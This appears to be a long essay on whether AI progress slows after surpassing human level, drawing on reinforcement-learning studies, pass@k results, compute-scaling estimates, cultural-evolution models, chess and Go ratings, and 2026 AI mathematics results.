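*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) applied the same cycle to the board game Hex and called it Expert Iteration. It compares the network to quick intuition and the search to slow deliberation, and notes that people also improve their intuitions through repeated study.

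### Why the loop needs an outside check

Thinking for longer helps only if it adds information that the first impression lacked. In Go, the rules supply that information by determining who wins. If the network overestimates its chances in some kind of position, it will lose games from that position, and training will correct the estimate. As a second check, the team had each new network play 400 games against the best one so far. The new network took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the time.

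A model that trains on its own unchecked output can lose knowledge, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain rare word, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. Even if the model has learned this frequency exactly, there is a 37% chance that none of its sentences contains the word, in which case the successor can't learn it. If every successor does the same, the word has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Rare facts and unusual ways of solving a problem can be lost in the same way.

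The same process can improve a model when its answers are checked. Suppose a language model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts, there is a 94% chance that at least one is right. A mediocre model combined with a program that recognises correct answers can therefore solve problems well, much as a mediocre Go model can play well when combined with search. Training the model on the correct attempts makes it more likely to succeed the first time.

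The checker also limits how much a model can improve this way. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 30 are right and 70 are wrong, and the checker misses the same mistake in 7 of the wrong ones. It passes 37 answers, 81% of them right. A model that learns to reproduce those answers will be right 81% of the time, but further rounds won't help, because the checker now accepts everything the model writes. This is why Cotton-Barratt's proposal to train models on the results of their own long reflection is more promising in mathematics than in business strategy. Longer reflection may produce better ideas in either field, but a computer can discard the bad ones only in mathematics.

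### The argument that practice adds nothing new

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so practice must have given it nearly all its skill. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing before it practises, so reinforcement learning may only make it more reliable at using skills it already has.

Researchers try to distinguish the two possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

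pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of more than 99%. So pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves the problem, and pass@k for a large k is meant to measure whether it can solve it at all.

Yue and colleagues used this measure in 2025 to argue that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. According to Qu's summary of their findings in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), trained models did much better than their base models on a single attempt, but when both had many attempts, the base models often caught up and sometimes overtook the trained ones. An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen.

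| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training nearly doubled the average score on one attempt, but it also removed a rare solution to the second problem.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this kind of training has trouble going further because, as with R1-Zero, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, a set of 16 attempts will include a success only about 1.6% of the time. The model therefore gets the least feedback on problems just beyond its ability, which could teach it the most.

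If Yue and colleagues are right in general, reinforcement learning can't take language models far beyond what their training text made possible. That would support Cotton-Barratt's expectation of a slowdown near human level, and it would make AlphaGo Zero a poor guide to what language models can gain from practice.

### Evidence from 2026

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found evidence for the argument. They identified 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they let the original model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once and was right on about 24% of attempts.

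In another small model, much of the early improvement came from presenting answers in the required format. Du and colleagues found that the internal features training strengthened most were associated with things like line breaks and mathematical symbols. When they strengthened the same features in the untrained model, its score, which counted only correct answers in the right format, rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as after training.

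But when they continued training for another 2,000 steps and ignored formatting, the share of correct answers rose from 30% to 41%. Longer practice therefore also improved the model's reasoning, but this result doesn't show whether the model could solve any problems that had been beyond its ability. The test of 29 problems is also weak evidence on this question, because it included only problems that the trained model solved with its single most probable answer. New ability would more likely show up on harder problems, which the trained model might solve only occasionally.

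Models that use tools may gain more. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool. They trained one copy to imitate expert solutions to 200 questions, and another practised the same questions by reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of 100 new problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts.

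| Kind of problem | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

An example of the last kind is a question about the nationality of a film's director, since the model has to identify the director before it can look up their nationality. On these questions, the model that had practised did no better than the original with few attempts, but it pulled ahead as both made more. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

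But the lead is small. The trained model solved five questions that the original never did, and failed on one that the original solved. If each of those six changes were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The difference between practice and imitation is harder to attribute to chance. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Mathematics results did not change, but this is not evidence against reinforcement learning because the training included no mathematics.

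*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks on training a model to search documents, shows a larger effect. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on biomedical questions, the model's best score from two attempts was higher than the original model's best score from 16. The trained model also outscored the original at every number of attempts the team tested.

In a separate experiment, Databricks looked at questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. After one round of training on other questions, the model solved 37% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Some of these questions had probably been solvable all along. A model that solves a question on 2% of attempts has a 72% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 even if it hasn't learned anything. Finding out how much of the 37% reflects new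 skill would require many more attempts by the original model.

Cai and colleagues tried to help models learn from problems they couldn't solve. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the learner trained on them before practising by reinforcement learning. The team repeated this three times. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points compared with the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

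We can't credit the gain to practice alone, because the models also had help from a teacher. But it shows that a few demonstrations can help a model learn from practice on problems that would otherwise be too hard. A model that has surpassed every available teacher would have to get this help elsewhere, for example by practising on easier versions of the problem first.

Qu argues that the results differ because the models started with different abilities. If a model can already produce complete solutions now and then, reinforcement learning mainly makes it do so more often. If it can do each step but can't combine them, practice can teach it to, as long as it succeeds occasionally. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably has to learn those another way first.

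In Qu's own experiments, small language models that could carry out every step reliably still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. This fits the results of Cai and colleagues, and may also explain why Zhai and colleagues found that practice beat imitation most clearly on questions where one search depends on another. It is uncertain how well this finding applies to the largest models, since all these experiments used much smaller ones.

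### What pass@k cannot show

A model that fails to solve a problem in 256 attempts might still be able to solve it. No finite number of failed attempts can prove that the model would never find a solution, because it might find one only once in a million tries.

A correct answer can also be misleading, because the model may have guessed it. Cai and colleagues used problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a pass@256 of about 23%. Researchers can reduce this problem by reading a sample of the solutions that reached the correct answer and checking whether the reasoning is valid.

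Making existing behaviour more likely can create a skill. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a model picks the right step half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the proof 36% of the time. Practice only made the model more likely to take steps it already took half the time, but it can now prove a theorem that, for practical purposes, it couldn't prove before.

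AlphaGo Zero clearly learned new skill through practice, but a test that allowed unlimited attempts would not detect it. Even before training, its network gave every legal move some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually have played any game of Go, including the best ones. Forecasts therefore need to consider whether practice brings solutions within a feasible number of attempts.

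These gains can also build on each other. If practice on easier problems raises a model's success rate on a harder one from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 50, the harder problem starts to provide useful feedback. A test that compares the base model with the model after one period of training may miss this. To train the search model in *KARL*, Databricks used the improved model from each round to produce the training data for the next. The model's score on the biomedical questions rose from 66 to 85 over three rounds without levelling off.

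Zhai and colleagues' explanation of their results also blurs the distinction between new and existing skill. They found that reinforcement learning had shifted their model towards strategies it already sometimes used, and that most of the improvement came from how the model used the information it found. They still count this as new ability because it let the model answer questions it had failed 64 times.

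### How much computing power practice needs

Even if practice adds new skill, it may require too much computing power to take AI far. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, analyzed charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. He estimated that raising a model's score on AIME problems from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. Letting the model think for longer achieves the same gain with about 100 times as much computing power per answer.

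Ord also compared reinforcement learning with the original training on text, in which each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much computing power as the one before. He estimated that to match the improvement between successive models, reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much computing power as companies were then using for it.

The early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because companies started with so little of it. If it accounts for 1% of the cost of training a model, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. Once it costs as much as the original training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that the two costs were already equal for its Grok 4 model by July 2025.

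Ord attributes much of the inefficiency to how little information the model receives. In next-token prediction, it gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then find out only whether the final answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, the result contains on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. Practice therefore becomes less informative as problems get harder for the model, and harder problems usually need longer attempts too.

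These estimates are rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of one of the main charts, and most of the evidence came from a few tests of one company's models. Ord also measured the effect of using more computing power with much the same methods. Better methods could require less computing power, just as AlphaGo Zero needed only days to surpass a program that DeepMind had trained for months.

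Evidence from later experiments is mixed. Ord thought that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive. But *KARL* reports that its final search model cost less per question than the model it started from and scored about 6 points higher across six kinds of search task. On one of them, the typical search shrank from 50 steps to 20 after the first round of training. Du and colleagues found that internal features gained about 86% of their added strength in the first 50 training steps, while reasoning took much longer to improve. That fits Ord's view that the easy gains come early.

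Neither experiment comes close to the scale Ord was writing about. Seven months after he published his estimate, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, so the cost did not stop models from making important new discoveries. But the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning had become more efficient or OpenAI had spent more on it.

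## Is discovering much harder than copying?

Ord's estimates suggest that a language model gains ability far more efficiently from human text than from practice. The soft-cap argument rests on the broader assumption that discovering any skill takes much more work than copying it. Biologists and anthropologists have long studied this difference in animals and people, and computer scientists now study it in artificial agents.

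Copying saves more work for some skills than for others. Boyd and Richerson (1996) observed that social learning in other species mostly spreads behaviour that individuals could have learned alone. For example, a young rat comes to prefer a food after smelling it on other rats' fur, but it could have tried the food by itself. The bumblebees with the puzzle box are an exception, since none of them opened it without a demonstrator. Many human skills are also too hard for one person to discover alone, because they build on the work of many earlier people.

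So the premise of the soft-cap argument is often true. But only one member of a group has to make a discovery, and the others can then copy it. How fast the group improves also depends on how many members search, how well the others copy, and how long a discovery stays useful.

### Rogers' paradox

*Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers, 1988) showed that when the world keeps changing, a group that contains copiers need not do better than one in which everyone works things out alone, even if copying takes little effort.

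Suppose that using the right bait is worth 1 point a year to a fisher. Experimenters always find the right bait, but the search costs them 0.4 points, so they keep 0.6. Copiers pay nothing and use whatever a random member of the group used last year. Each year there is a 20% chance that the right bait changes. If p is the share of copiers and u is the chance of a change, a copier earns on average

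(1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

This is the formula that *Does Culture Evolve?* uses to reproduce Rogers' results, with free copying and a benefit of 1.

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Experimenter's payoff | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 35% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 62.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

As long as copiers earn more than experimenters, more people take up copying. But copiers then copy one another more often, so they keep using old bait for longer. The share of copiers settles at 62.5%, where both types earn 0.6 and the group does no better than if nobody copied. *Model 18*, a tutorial, notes that this contradicts the common claim that culture benefits a population on average. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* found that this paradox remains when a model includes people of different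 ages.

The paradox depends on people choosing whatever works best for them individually. If the share of copiers were held at 35%, the group would average 0.64. The gain would be much larger if the bait changed less often. With only a 1% chance of change each year, a group with 85% copiers would average 0.89, but people choosing for themselves would still copy until the average fell to 0.60.

### Copying first and experimenting later

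Rogers' learners either always copy or always experiment. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* uses Rogers' paradox as an example of what can go wrong when models make agents too simple. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) studied a more flexible learner, who copies first and experiments only if the result is disappointing.

In the fishing example, a group of these critical social learners would all start with last year's bait, which still works four years out of five. In the other years, they would all lose 0.4 points finding the new one. Their average payoff would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, compared with 0.60 for a group of experimenters.

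Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure experimenting. Once it is common, other strategies can't displace it unless copying is very unreliable, the environment changes very often, or copying takes much more effort than experimenting.

However, a critical social learner differs from a copier only if it can notice when a copied answer fails. A fisher can see that nothing is biting, but if most patients would have recovered anyway, a doctor who copies a useless treatment may never find out that it doesn't work.

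A learner's own ability also affects how much it gains from others. In the simulations of *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, natural selection favoured social learning most among learners of moderate capacity, and more strongly in complex environments. A learner that becomes more capable may therefore have less use for learning from others, but it may have more if it also takes on harder problems.

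### How bad copies can produce better skills

A fisher can find the right bait alone in a season, but nobody could invent a seagoing canoe that way. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) modelled how a group can develop skills like canoe-building even when most members copy poorly.

In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse, but a few surpass that person through luck, a useful mistake or an experiment. The copiers' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak lies α below the best person's skill, and β measures how widely the results spread.

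Two facts about this distribution give the model's main result. In a group of N people, the best is on average β ln N above the group's average. The average copy falls short of the best by α − 0.577β. Subtracting the shortfall from the lead gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Suppose α is 5 and β is 1. The average copy is then 4.42 points worse than the original, and only about one copier in 150 surpasses it. In a group of 20, the best person is 3.0 points above average, so average skill falls by 1.4 points each generation. In a group of 200, the best person is 5.3 points above average, so average skill rises by 0.9. After seven generations, the average member of the larger group would be better than its best member was at the start.

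Skill grows only if N exceeds

e^(α/β − 0.577)

which is about 83 in this example. The number rises quickly for skills that are harder to copy.

| α/β | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,551 |

If skills become harder to copy as they advance, so that α/β rises, a group of fixed size will eventually stop improving. If α/β stays constant as skills advance, the rate of progress also stays constant.

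### Tasmania and objections to the model

Henrich developed the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost useful skills. Rising seas separated the island from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait used nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. Henrich suggests that the island had too few learners to maintain difficult skills but enough to maintain easier ones.

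Some researchers argue instead that Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they no longer needed them, for instance because grease kept people warmer than clothes did. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is at least as cold, kept sewn clothing, nets and bone-tipped arrows. The evidence that Tasmanians ever fished is also uncertain, since the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, but Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on this. Anthropologists still disagree about how far population size explains the complexity of people's tools.

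Population size also has a fairly weak effect in Henrich's model. His example of skill loss is a drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000. In his formula, this would turn progress into decline only for skills with α/β between about 7.5 and 8.9. He didn't measure α or β for any real skill, so we can't tell from the Tasmanian record whether the lost skills were in this range.

The model also assumes that everyone can identify the best person and learn from them. Henrich shows that if people copy their parents part of the time instead, progress or decline slows but the number of learners needed stays the same. The model further assumes that a lucky copier can surpass the best person by any amount. Henrich gets similar results with another distribution, but that distribution also has a long upper tail. If luck could take a copier only slightly beyond the best person, adding more learners would soon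 stop helping.

### Learning along a chain

Experimenters can study how skills accumulate by having each participant learn from the one before. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 study by Cornish and colleagues in which people tried to memorise random sequences. Each later participant was given the sequences the previous one had recalled, and the recalled sequences grew longer along the chain. Part of the improvement may have come from the sequences becoming easier to remember, since people tend to forget what is hard and pass on something easier.

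Cook and colleagues built similar chains of artificial agents. The agents had to predict the digits of a hidden sequence, visit goals in an order they couldn't see, or find a short route between cities whose positions were partly hidden. In one version, each new agent tried a task several times. It could always see the best agent of the previous generation on its first try, saw that agent less often on later tries, and worked alone on the last.

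The team had trained the agents beside an expert that sometimes made mistakes, so that they would learn not to follow others blindly. On all three tasks, chains of agents did better than a single agent with the same total experience, even though each new agent in a chain had to learn what the last one knew. But the experimenters' program chose which agent the next generation would watch, so the agents didn't have to find the best teacher themselves.

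### Agents that outgrow an expert

Artificial agents can also surpass an expert directly, though greater knowledge is not always the reason. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020), agents moved around a grid and had to visit three goals in a hidden order. They earned 1 point for each correct visit and lost 1.5 for each wrong one. Agents that trained alone learned to visit one goal and stop, because the first visit always earned a point.

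Agents that trained among experts with ordinary reinforcement learning did the same, because an agent that gets no reward while watching an expert learns nothing from watching. When Ndousse and colleagues also trained the agents to predict what they would see next, most of them scored higher than the experts.

The agents did this by waiting while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties, then following it along the correct route. As in Rogers' model, this works only while somebody else is willing to explore. One agent became so dependent on experts that it performed worse alone as training continued. When it trained alone 75% of the time, it kept its skill and did better alone than agents that had never had an expert. The experts' skill also mattered, and agents surpassed less skilled experts in only one run in five.

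Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, got further in a three-dimensional version of the task with at least four goals. They measured how much an agent relied on an expert with

½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's score and the other terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, for the first half, or not at all. An agent that can only follow scores about 0.75. One that also remembers the route after the expert leaves scores about 1, and one that doesn't need the expert scores about 0.

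During training, the measure rose to 0.75, then to nearly 1, and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's performance kept improving. By the end, the agent could find the correct order by experimenting and then complete the route more efficiently than the expert. An agent trained without an expert learned only to avoid the goals. The agent therefore needed the expert only at first, much as a few demonstrations helped language models start learning from problems they couldn't solve.

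But the improvement on the expert was small. The expert was a simple program that went through the centre of each goal, although touching the edge was enough.

### Groups of language models

Language models don't automatically balance copying and searching well. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, gave groups of ten agents 25 options with unknown payoffs and 100 rounds to choose among them. An agent could look at another's last choice and its result, but thinking about whom to copy used tokens. A simple algorithm earned more when it could observe others, but none of the three language models clearly did in comparisons between groups that had used the same number of tokens.

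With GPT-OSS-20B, about 93% of copied options were better than anything the copier had found alone. Yet the group tried fewer options and earned 21% less in total than agents that couldn't observe one another. Each copier made a sensible choice, but copying reduced the variety the group needed, which is the problem Rogers identified. Requiring agents to try something new in 15% of rounds increased exploration but didn't give social groups a reliable advantage.

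In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised their own instructions for a task. Copying helped one model improve sooner and let another use a third fewer tokens, but with neither model were copying agents clearly more accurate than independent agents at the same cost. By the end, the instructions of all five GPT-OSS-120B agents typically descended from a single early revision when the agents could copy, compared with nearly five when they could not.

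The timing of copying also mattered. Agents based on GLM-5.3-Flash finished 3.0 percentage points ahead of independent agents when they spread four observations over the whole run. They finished only about 0.6 points ahead when they made all four in the first ten rounds, probably because their peers hadn't yet produced much worth copying.

These models were fairly small, and they had difficulty partly because they search poorly. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of agents looked for the highest payoff on a hidden landscape. Groups using a standard statistical search method averaged 97 to 100 points, while groups of language models averaged 84 to 97.

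Larger models can gain much more from working together. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight unknown mathematical functions. Each copy could measure each function eight times before predicting its other values. On a scale where always guessing zero scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1, Google's Argon 4 scored 0.629 when its copies worked alone and 0.943 when they had a message board. Nobody had told them to cooperate. In one run, they asked one another not to use their measurements until they had agreed on a plan.

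Only two of the other 12 models, both from OpenAI, improved substantially, by about 0.1 each. Their gains largely disappeared when each copy could take 32 measurements. Five copies with eight measurements each have 40 between them, so much of the benefit probably came from sharing data. The OpenAI models also gained little with only four measurements each, when help from other copies would have been most useful, because the copies rarely noticed they were working on the same functions.

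### What changes with many copies

AI systems avoid one of the main difficulties in Henrich's model. A developer can copy a trained network exactly, so α is zero and the next copy loses nothing. An AI company is therefore unlikely to lose skills as the Tasmanians apparently did. But β is also zero, so copying never produces an improvement by accident. New skill has to come from copies that later have different experiences or try different things. Other copies can still misunderstand findings shared as written notes.

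A company can also run far more learners than most human groups contain. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI coordinated about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Henrich's formula, 10,000 learners can keep improving a skill with α/β as high as 9.8, while the limit for 83 learners is 5.

That comparison assumes that the learners differ from one another as much as people do. Copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If this halved β in the earlier example, the number of learners needed would rise from 83 to about 12,400. Developers can partly make up for this similarity by using different models or giving each copy a different part of the problem.

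A company's agents can also avoid Rogers' paradox, which arises because individuals copy whenever that benefits them most. The company can instead decide how many of its agents explore, and pay for their exploration. If one agent spends a thousand hours on a discovery that a million others can use, that is less than four seconds of work for each agent that benefits.

Sharing a discovery doesn't make the next one easier, though, unless the next one builds on it. The extra copies also need something to experiment on. In Henrich's model, each additional learner makes another attempt at the skill. In AI research, 1,000 copies that share enough computing power for ten experiments can make only ten attempts at a time, however many ideas they have, so their rate of progress may be closer to that of ten learners than 1,000.

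## Did progress slow where AI passed people?

If copying is much easier than discovering, AI progress should have slowed in the fields where AI has already overtaken people. Suppose AI gained 10 points a year on some scale while catching up with the best people. Under a severe soft cap, it might gain only 1 or 2 points a year after passing them. A handicap of 1.5, like the one in the earlier example, would cut the gain to about 7 points a year at first. If passing human level makes no difference, AI would keep gaining 10 points a year.

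Few measures of AI have everything we need to tell these cases apart: a scale that extends beyond the best human performance, measurements both below and above human level, and some record of the computing power and money behind the progress.

### Tests that hide progress

Most tests have a maximum score of 100%. Suppose a human expert scores 90% on a test, and a model that halves its errors every year scores 80%, 90%, 95% and then 97.5%. It gains 10 points in the year it catches up with the expert, then 5, then 2.5. A chart of its scores would show progress slowing at human level, even though the model is still halving its errors every year.

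Real tests also leave little room for scores above those of the best people. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a computer science PhD student scored about 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, according to figures Cunningham cites. Those two scores are about 50 points apart, but anyone better than the medallist could score at most 10 points higher.

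Tests that treat human labels as the truth can make progress look like decline. If the labellers are right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a model that copies their answers, including the mistakes, scores 100%, while a model that is always right scores 95%. In content moderation, the right answer is usually defined as whatever most paid raters or a senior employee decide, so there is no way to show that a system judges better than they do.

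Some researchers have responded by building tests from questions that current models get wrong. These tests expose weaknesses, but models start with low scores by design, so the later rise in scores is a poor measure of how fast models improve.

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the history and future of AI, found that image classifiers took three years to go from matching an untrained person to matching a trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet can't show whether progress slowed after that.

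### Chess and Go

A chess rating depends on results against other players and has no known maximum. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the human range from about 800 points for a beginner to 2,882, Magnus Carlsen's record from 2014. The first complete chess program, from around 1957, seems to have played at beginner level, so there is no period below the human range to compare. The program Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, and the best program of July 2020 was rated 3,558. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* rates the leading program of 1984 at 1,631.

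| Period | Rating at start | Rating at end | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 | 1,631 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1,631 | 2,902 | 58 |
| 2006–2020 (above human level) | 2,902 | 3,558 | 47 |

Over the whole human range, programs gained 43 points a year, slightly less than they gained beyond it. But the rating for 1957 comes from a book that doesn't give a source, while the other three come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association. On the Swedish ratings alone, the pace fell by about a fifth. This made little difference in practice, since each year's best program could expect to score about 58% against the previous year's before 2006 and about 57% afterwards.

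A handicap of 1.5 would have cut the pace from 58 points a year to 39, and a soft cap that made progress ten times harder would have cut it to 6. The ratings rule out anything like that soft cap for chess programs, but we can't tell from them whether there was a small handicap or none. Stronger programs also draw more often, which brings their results closer together and can make ratings rise more slowly even if play keeps improving.

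Slower growth in hardware speed might account for the whole slowdown. The 1984 program ran on a 4 MHz processor, a leading 2005 program on one at 1,200 MHz, and the leading 2020 program on one at 3,600 MHz. Clock speed rose 300-fold on the way to human level and only threefold after it, although this understates the later gains because newer processors do more in each cycle. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that faster computers explain 30–50% of recent progress in chess programs and better algorithms explain the rest. If that holds for the whole period after 2006, algorithms contributed about 23 to 33 points a year. We would need the same breakdown for the years before 2006 to tell whether the gains from algorithms slowed.

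*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. They had passed beginner level by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo covered the last part of that range in less than two years. The table combines DeepMind's published ratings with the date of each program's match against a leading player or, for AlphaGo Zero, the date of publication.

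| Program | Date | Rating | Points gained per month since the last program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4,858 | 80 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 65 |

The pace nearly halved as the programs passed the best players, but that may not mean progress slowed at human level. The dates show when each program played or when DeepMind published it, not when it reached that strength. AlphaGo Master had won its 60 online games by January 2017, and counting from then would change the last two figures to 112 and 36 points a month. AlphaGo Zero was also trained from scratch. Even 36 points a month would take a player from losing three quarters of their games against a rival to winning three quarters of them in less than a year. The largest change in pace came when DeepMind introduced a new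 method, while its programs were still weaker than the best people.

Neither chess nor Go is a good test of what happens when a learner surpasses its teachers. Most chess programs of this period didn't learn by imitating human games. They searched through enormous numbers of moves and judged positions by rules that programmers had written, so passing the world champion didn't remove anything they relied on. AlphaGo did start from human games, but it was already improving by playing against itself before it surpassed the best human players. Its history shows that a program can move from imitation to practice without a long pause, at least when the rules of a game determine the score.

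The top of the human range also changes. AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because leading players now learn from them.

### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

Theorems have no rating scale, so the evidence from mathematics is which problems AI has solved and when. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May, as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In August, Claude made progress on the distribution of prime numbers, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.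 On 6 October it released hundreds of results. Williams counts 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives Quanta Magazine's figure of 377, most of them from a single prompt.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, six months after the unit distance result. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a standard estimate. Up to one million, the estimate is 78,628 primes and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error at one million is below about 550, and that the error never grows much faster than √x.

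Alpöge and Claude adapted a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used for a related problem. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution, many times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so if each of N solutions counts as m zeros, then

N ≤ d/m

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a zero that counts m times. According to Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude suggested imitating such a zero with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X lifts.

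Alpöge supplied some of the direction. He led Claude in combining ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting in which to apply them. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the work also built on another company's AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

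The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Volunteers report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that the code compiles, that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checkers accept it. Nobody had to understand the proof to establish that it was correct. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge himself has not mastered large parts of it.

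The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed less human help. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether some set of choices meets every condition. Trying every set takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this limit. Anthropic published another the next day.

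According to a statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of Claude produced the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", using 14 million output tokens, or roughly 10 million words. Employees then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement doesn't describe how Anthropic trained the model, so it can't show whether the ability came mainly from human text or from practice.

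The discovery has no direct practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best version of the algorithm tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 choices and conditions, which is far more than any computer could store. A system can therefore make a major discovery about algorithms without producing an algorithm that would speed up AI research.

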